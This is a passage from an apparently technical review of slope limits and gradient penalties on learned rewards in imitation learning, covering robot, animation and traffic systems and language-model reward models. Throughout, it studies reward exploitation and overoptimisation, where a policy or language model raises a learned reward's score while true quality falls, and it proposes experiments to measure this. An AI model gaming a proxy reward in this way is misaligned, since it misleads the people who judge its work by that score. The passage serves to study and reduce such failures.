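NEAR's reward varies more gradually than AMP's and does not respond to the policy, so either difference could explain an advantage on some motions. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that a reward that settles is useful even without an explicit slope limit. But Blondé and colleagues' results with random expert distillation, a fixed reward, show that fixing a reward is not enough if it barely distinguishes good from mediocre behaviour.

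None of these experiments varies a slope limit on the reward, freezes the reward and then compares learned with true return, though existing benchmarks make this feasible. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a good starting point because its frozen rewards already work and Xiao and colleagues' Wasserstein method updates its reward in the same way, but with a slope penalty. Researchers could learn rewards with logit-style slope limits such as 0.1, 1 and 10, and without a limit. They would need to rescale every reward so that the expert beats a random policy by the same amount, since otherwise a tighter limit may only strengthen the randomness bonus relative to the reward. A further set of rewards trained with dropout, tuned to the same accuracy on held-out demonstrations, would control for reduced memorisation.

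They would then train many new policies on each frozen reward for much longer than usual, recording the learned and true returns throughout. Suppose the expert scores 100 on both measures. If the unlimited reward leads to a learned return of 300 and a true return of 20, while the limited reward leads to 120 and 90, the limit has reduced exploitation. If both returns are 40 with the unlimited reward and 95 with the limited one, the limit has only made the reward easier to optimise. Repeating the runs while the discriminator keeps learning would show how much of the protection comes from its corrections.

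This test can also be run on language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then freeze it, at least for a while, and optimise the language model against it. Too much optimisation, called overoptimisation, raises the reward model's score while the answers get worse. Collecting human judgements at every step is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022 used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

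Adding slope limits to the smaller models would show whether the fall starts later or becomes shallower. Text answers have no natural distance between them, so the limit would have to apply to the numerical representations inside the model. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may have very similar representations, and a strict limit would then force the reward model to give them nearly the same score.

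## Evidence from robots, animated characters and traffic simulation

Engineers who train walking robots, animated characters or simulated drivers rarely freeze the learned reward. They keep training the discriminator and often add rewards of their own, which makes reward errors hard to isolate. But their systems show how the gradient penalty works with recorded human and animal motion, on complicated bodies and sometimes on real robots.

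### Adversarial motion priors

An animator may want a character to reach a target while moving like a person. It is easy to score whether the character reaches the target, but harder to score its style of movement. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a hand-written task reward and a style reward from a discriminator trained on motion recordings. When the character had a task, each reward had a weight of one half.

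The discriminator scores pairs of successive states, because the recordings show how the body moved but not which actions produced the movement. Its loss is

E_expert[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) · E_expert[‖∇D‖²],

with w = 10. Here D is an unbounded score and not a probability. The first two terms pull it towards 1 on recordings and −1 on the character's motion. The last is a gradient penalty with a target of 0, applied only at the expert's data. Peng and colleagues argue that a slope there can push the policy past the recorded motion and make training oscillate.

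The style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²).

A score of 1 gives the maximum reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. The reward falls again for scores above 1, so a motion that the discriminator overrates with a score of 3 also gets no reward. Where the reward is positive, its slope is |D − 1|/2 times the slope of D, so it never exceeds the slope of D, a limit that GAIL's reward lacks.

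This formula limits false peaks more directly than the penalty does, because it caps the style reward of every motion at what a perfect imitation earns, while the penalty acts only at the recordings. But a false peak can still earn as much style reward as good imitation, and the task reward can then make its total reward higher.

Peng and colleagues tested the penalty by training characters without it to imitate single recorded motions, such as a backflip. Performance fluctuated widely during training, and the finished motions had visible flaws. Characters trained with the penalty learned many skills substantially faster, and the researchers found it the most important of the components they removed. They measured performance as the distance between the character's joints and the recorded ones, so the improvement could not have come from a discriminator that merely gave higher rewards.

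The penalty may have helped by preventing the discriminator from memorising the recording. The backflip recording lasts 1.75 seconds, or about 50 steps at the policy's 30 steps per second, while the discriminator has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The ablation did not test whether dropout, weight decay or slower discriminator training would help as much.

Some characters learned the wrong behaviour even with the penalty. Instead of doing a front flip, one shuffled forwards and avoided falling. When Peng and colleagues left velocities out of the discriminator's input, a character that should have rolled tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. They describe such results as locally optimal behaviour. To tell whether the second character was exploiting the reward, we would need to know whether the fixed pose earned more learned reward than a proper roll.

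The recordings can also make the style reward wrong for the task. In one task, a humanoid had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. When trained with recordings of walking, jogging and running, it earned 90% of the possible task reward. With walking alone it earned 46%, because it kept walking when it needed to run. A smoother style reward would not have fixed this, because the recordings would still have lacked the faster gaits.

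### From characters to robots

Many humanoid robot systems have since adopted motion priors, usually with the penalty. *PhysHSI* (2025) includes the penalty in an object-handling system. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to reduce training instability, and *ADP* (2026) uses it to steady training around the reference data. *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoids to box, adds it because discriminators often suffer from mode collapse, where the policy learns only a few of the demonstrated motions. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* lists it as an optional stabiliser. The stated reasons all concern training, so the penalty's popularity does not show that it prevents reward exploitation.

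To make the policy's actions smoother, *DAMP* (2026) penalises the squared gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the state. As with Memarian and colleagues' sensitivity measure, a policy can reduce this penalty by acting more randomly, without making its average action smoother. The penalty also leaves the learned reward unchanged.

### A backflip from hand-held demonstrations

In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) taught the four-legged robot Solo 8 by carrying it through each motion by hand. They recorded only the movement of its body, because its joints did not move as they would in a real jump. Their method, WASABI, has no separate task reward and trains the discriminator with a Wasserstein loss, a gradient penalty at the recordings and weight decay.

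The researchers compared it with AMP's least-squares method, which they adapted to the same problem. The table gives the distance between the robot's motion and the demonstrations after aligning them in time, so lower is better.

| Motion | WASABI | Least squares | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Stand on hind legs | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

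The least-squares version did slightly better on the wave but failed on the two hardest motions. Li and colleagues explain that its discriminator quickly learns to reject everything the robot does, and the clipped reward then stays at zero whether an attempt is close or far off. The Wasserstein score keeps falling with distance, so a slightly better attempt still gets a higher reward.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. For the backflip, the two versions differ in the loss, the reward formula, the discriminator's optimiser, both learning rates, the number of steps in the discriminator's input and the weight of the imitation reward. WASABI's discriminator had a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than in the other version. In a wide search, Orsini and colleagues found that a very low rate can make a regulariser unnecessary. The published settings also list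 a single penalty weight of 5 without distinguishing the versions, so both may have used the same penalty.

Testing every combination of those seven differences would take 128 configurations, or 256 if the penalty were also switched on and off. A much smaller experiment would remove only the penalty from the finished system and retune the discriminator's learning rate. Without that experiment, the results show that the complete system works, but not how much the penalty contributes.

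WASABI also divides its reward by a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. If that estimate is 0.1, a discriminator slope of 1 becomes a reward slope of 10. The penalty therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the slope of the final reward.

Li and colleagues tested the leap, the wave and the backflip on the real robot. The distances were close to those in simulation, at 215 for the wave and 504 for the backflip. The policy for standing on the hind legs lost its balance on the real robot, but so did one trained on a hand-written reward. During training, the researchers varied the robot's mass, pushed it at random and added sensor noise, so the successful transfer can't be attributed to a smooth reward.

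### When a slope limit is too loose

In *HumanMimic*, Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated full-size humanoid, JAXON, to stand, walk and run from 43 seconds of reference motion. They started from the standard Wasserstein loss, which in their formula includes a gradient penalty with a target of 1. The critic soon gave the robot's motion large negative scores. The style reward was the exponential of the score, so it fell almost to zero and the policy failed to learn natural motion.

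A slope limit is loose when there are many inputs, and this critic takes 156 features as input for each pair of states. If the features were standardised and independent, a slope limit of 1 would still allow the scores of two typical pairs to differ by about 17.7, which would make one reward over 40 million times the other.

Tang and colleagues replaced the critic's score D in the Wasserstein part of the loss with tanh(ηD), where η is between 0.1 and 0.5. With η = 0.3, lowering a score from −10 to −20 improves that part of the loss by only about 0.005, so it barely pushes such scores lower. They also switched to a one-sided gradient penalty. This version trained steadily, while a version with GAIL's classification loss fluctuated and learned only a tiptoe walk.

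They ran each loss once, with the same random seed, and the successful version changed both the bound and the form of the penalty. Still, the plain version's failure shows that a gradient penalty doesn't guarantee a usable reward. They then moved the finished policy to a second simulator, where it recovered from pushes and climbed 5-centimetre steps. They left tests on the real robot for later.

*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses the same combination of a Wasserstein loss, a gradient penalty and a tanh bound. A version with the least-squares loss moved less naturally, and some of its kicks collapsed. This comparison also changes the loss, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

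### Off-policy motion priors and a soft arm

Most motion-prior systems learn on-policy, but the strongest argument for a smooth reward concerns off-policy learning. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, combined AMP with SAC, an off-policy method, and trained a simulated four-legged robot on less than two seconds of recorded dog movement. They kept AMP's zero-target penalty at the expert's data but weighted it at 0.01 instead of 10. The smaller weight fits Blondé and colleagues' finding that a target of 0 worked only with a very small weight. They did not train a version without the penalty, so their success doesn't show that off-policy learning needs it.

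They report that SAC earned more discriminator reward than an on-policy baseline and conclude that it imitated the dog better. But each method trained against its own discriminator, so one policy may score higher because its discriminator gives higher rewards overall, or because the policy exploits that discriminator's errors. The range of the robot's joint movements closely matched the dog's, which is better evidence of imitation. All the tests were in simulation.

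*Sensor-Space Based Robust Kinematic Control of Redundant Soft Manipulator by Learning* (Meng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without a gradient penalty. An air-powered soft arm learned from human demonstrations to work inside a cross-shaped pipe. Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss settled quickly, but the losses of the policy and the Q network became unstable. With it, all three losses changed more slowly and smoothly.

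This supports the claim that the penalty steadies training, but the comparison covers only the losses, not how well the arm moved. The loss can also be smooth when the reward is wrong. For example, a discriminator that gives every motion the same score can have a steady loss while the policy learns nothing.

Meng and colleagues tested the finished system on the real arm. When the arm followed a circle in open space, its average position error was 21.0 millimetres without demonstrations or a correction for the simulator's inaccuracies. The correction alone lowered the error to 11.6 millimetres. Adding demonstrations, and with them the whole adversarial component, lowered it only to 11.3, although the arm's roll error also fell from 3.0 to 1.6 degrees. In the pipe, the arm moved objects successfully, with average errors of 5 to 9 millimetres along each axis, but the researchers did not compare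 this with a system trained without the penalty.

### Traffic, where smoothness has a cost

The clearest evidence against smoothing comes from traffic simulation. *DecompGAIL* first trains a policy by behavioural cloning on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, then refines it with adversarial imitation. One policy drives all the vehicles. In the standard method, one discriminator scores each vehicle from its own movement, the map and its neighbours' movements together. The improved method scores the vehicle against the map and against each neighbour separately.

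Three gradient penalties were added to each method, all with a weight of 1. WGAN-GP pushes the gradient norm towards 1 at points sampled on lines between expert and learner data. R1 pushes it towards 0 on expert data, and R2 does the same on learner data. Higher scores mean that the simulated traffic matches real traffic more closely across 880 scenes.

| Discriminator and penalty | Overall realism | Movement | Interaction | Map | Collisions | Leaving the road |
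|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, none | 0.7674 | 0.4830 | 0.8012 | 0.8864 | 0.9494 | 0.9464 |
| Standard, WGAN-GP | 0.7723 | 0.5011 | 0.8111 | 0.8654 | 0.9538 | 0.9322 |
| Standard, R1 | 0.7776 | 0.5011 | 0.8198 | 0.8814 | 0.9704 | 0.9370 |
| Standard, R2 | 0.7706 | 0.5037 | 0.8091 | 0.8736 | 0.9484 | 0.9258 |
| Improved, none | 0.7889 | 0.5148 | 0.8283 | 0.8948 | 0.9837 | 0.9529 |
| Improved, WGAN-GP | 0.7865 | 0.5186 | 0.8255 | 0.8894 | 0.9796 | 0.9441 |
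| Improved, R1 | 0.7861 | 0.5157 | 0.8233 | 0.8928 | 0.9734 | 0.9493 |
| Improved, R2 | 0.7840 | 0.5145 | 0.8212 | 0.8900 | 0.9743 | 0.9469 |

Every penalty raised the standard method's overall realism score and lowered the improved method's. The policy scored 0.7836 after cloning, before any adversarial training. Without a penalty, the improved method raised that score by only 0.0053, and the penalties removed between 45% and 92% of the gain. Even with its best penalty, the standard method left the policy with a lower score than cloning alone.

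*DecompGAIL* explains that collisions and leaving the road have sharp boundaries, which a smooth discriminator can't represent well. Suppose two cars pass with a gap of 5 centimetres, and the discriminator's logit can change by at most 1 per metre. If D is 0.5 for a collision, it can't exceed about 0.512 for the near miss. For the logit to rise from −2 to 2, the cars would have to be four metres apart, so the discriminator must score either crashes too high or ordinary driving in the next lane too low.

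The explanation fits the road-edge results best. All three penalties lowered the map and off-road scores for both methods. But for the standard method, two of them improved the collision score and all three improved the interaction score. The penalties may have steadied that method's noisy reward, which could have outweighed the loss of sharpness.

The researchers tried only one penalty weight. A smaller one might have kept some of the steadiness with less of a downside. The table also doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated runs.

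Changing the inputs could also reduce the conflict by putting more distance between a near miss and a crash. Suppose the discriminator receives an extra feature that is 1 when vehicles touch and 0 otherwise. A collision then moves the input by at least 1, so a slope limit of 1 allows the logit to jump by 1. If the feature is 10 on contact, the logit can jump by 10 with the same limit.

### Judging a driver by other people's crashes

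The standard discriminator makes another error that a slope limit does not fix. It gives a low reward to a vehicle that drives well if two neighbours, controlled by the same policy, crash into each other. Such crashes are rare in the recordings, so the discriminator classifies the scene as simulated. When the researchers gave the discriminator data on more neighbours, its scores became more variable and overall realism fell.

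A linear example shows why a gradient penalty doesn't remove this error. One feature describes the vehicle's own driving and another describes its neighbours' driving. If the expert and learner averages differ by 0.1 on the first feature and by 1 on the second, the linear Wasserstein critic with slope 1 that best separates the averages gives the second feature ten times as much weight. Halving the slope limit halves both weights, so the reward still depends mostly on the neighbours' driving.

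The improved discriminator scores each pair of vehicles without data on the others, so it can no longer detect a crash between two neighbours. This change raised overall realism from 0.7674 to 0.7889, compared with 0.7776 for the best penalty. All other components stayed the same, which makes this comparison cleaner than most in robotics.

Some irrelevant information remains. The discriminator still sees each neighbour's past movement, so a neighbour's erratic driving may lower the reward of a vehicle that had nothing to do with it. The method reduces this influence by giving distant neighbours less weight. When the researchers weighted all neighbours equally, realism fell to 0.7819, below the policy's score before adversarial training.

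Żołna and colleagues' robot arms had the same problem when the discriminator used the positions of irrelevant blocks. In both cases, the designer has to decide which information the reward should ignore, since a slope limit does not determine this.

### Language models

Adversarial imitation can also train a language model to write like human experts, using a discriminator that compares the model's answers with theirs. As with a frozen reward model, a slope limit would have to apply to embeddings, the lists of numbers that the discriminator uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). No real text lies between two tokens' embeddings.

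Rewards for different answers can be far apart even if the slope is low at every real answer. Suppose the embeddings of "safe" and "unsafe" lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the logit at a point x between them is 5(3x² − 2x³). The two words' logits differ by 5, but the slope is zero at both, so a slope penalty applied only at real answers would have no effect.

Sampling between the two words would detect the rise, since the slope reaches 7.5 halfway. But the input there is an equal mix of both words, which no writer can produce. There is also no obvious way to draw such lines between answers of different lengths, because their words don't pair up.

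If the embeddings are trainable, the discriminator can avoid the penalty entirely. Moving the two words ten times further apart lowers the slope tenfold without changing either word's score. Freezing the embeddings prevents this, but two answers with very different embeddings may still be equally good. A cap on the size of the reward avoids both problems because it does not depend on the distance between texts.
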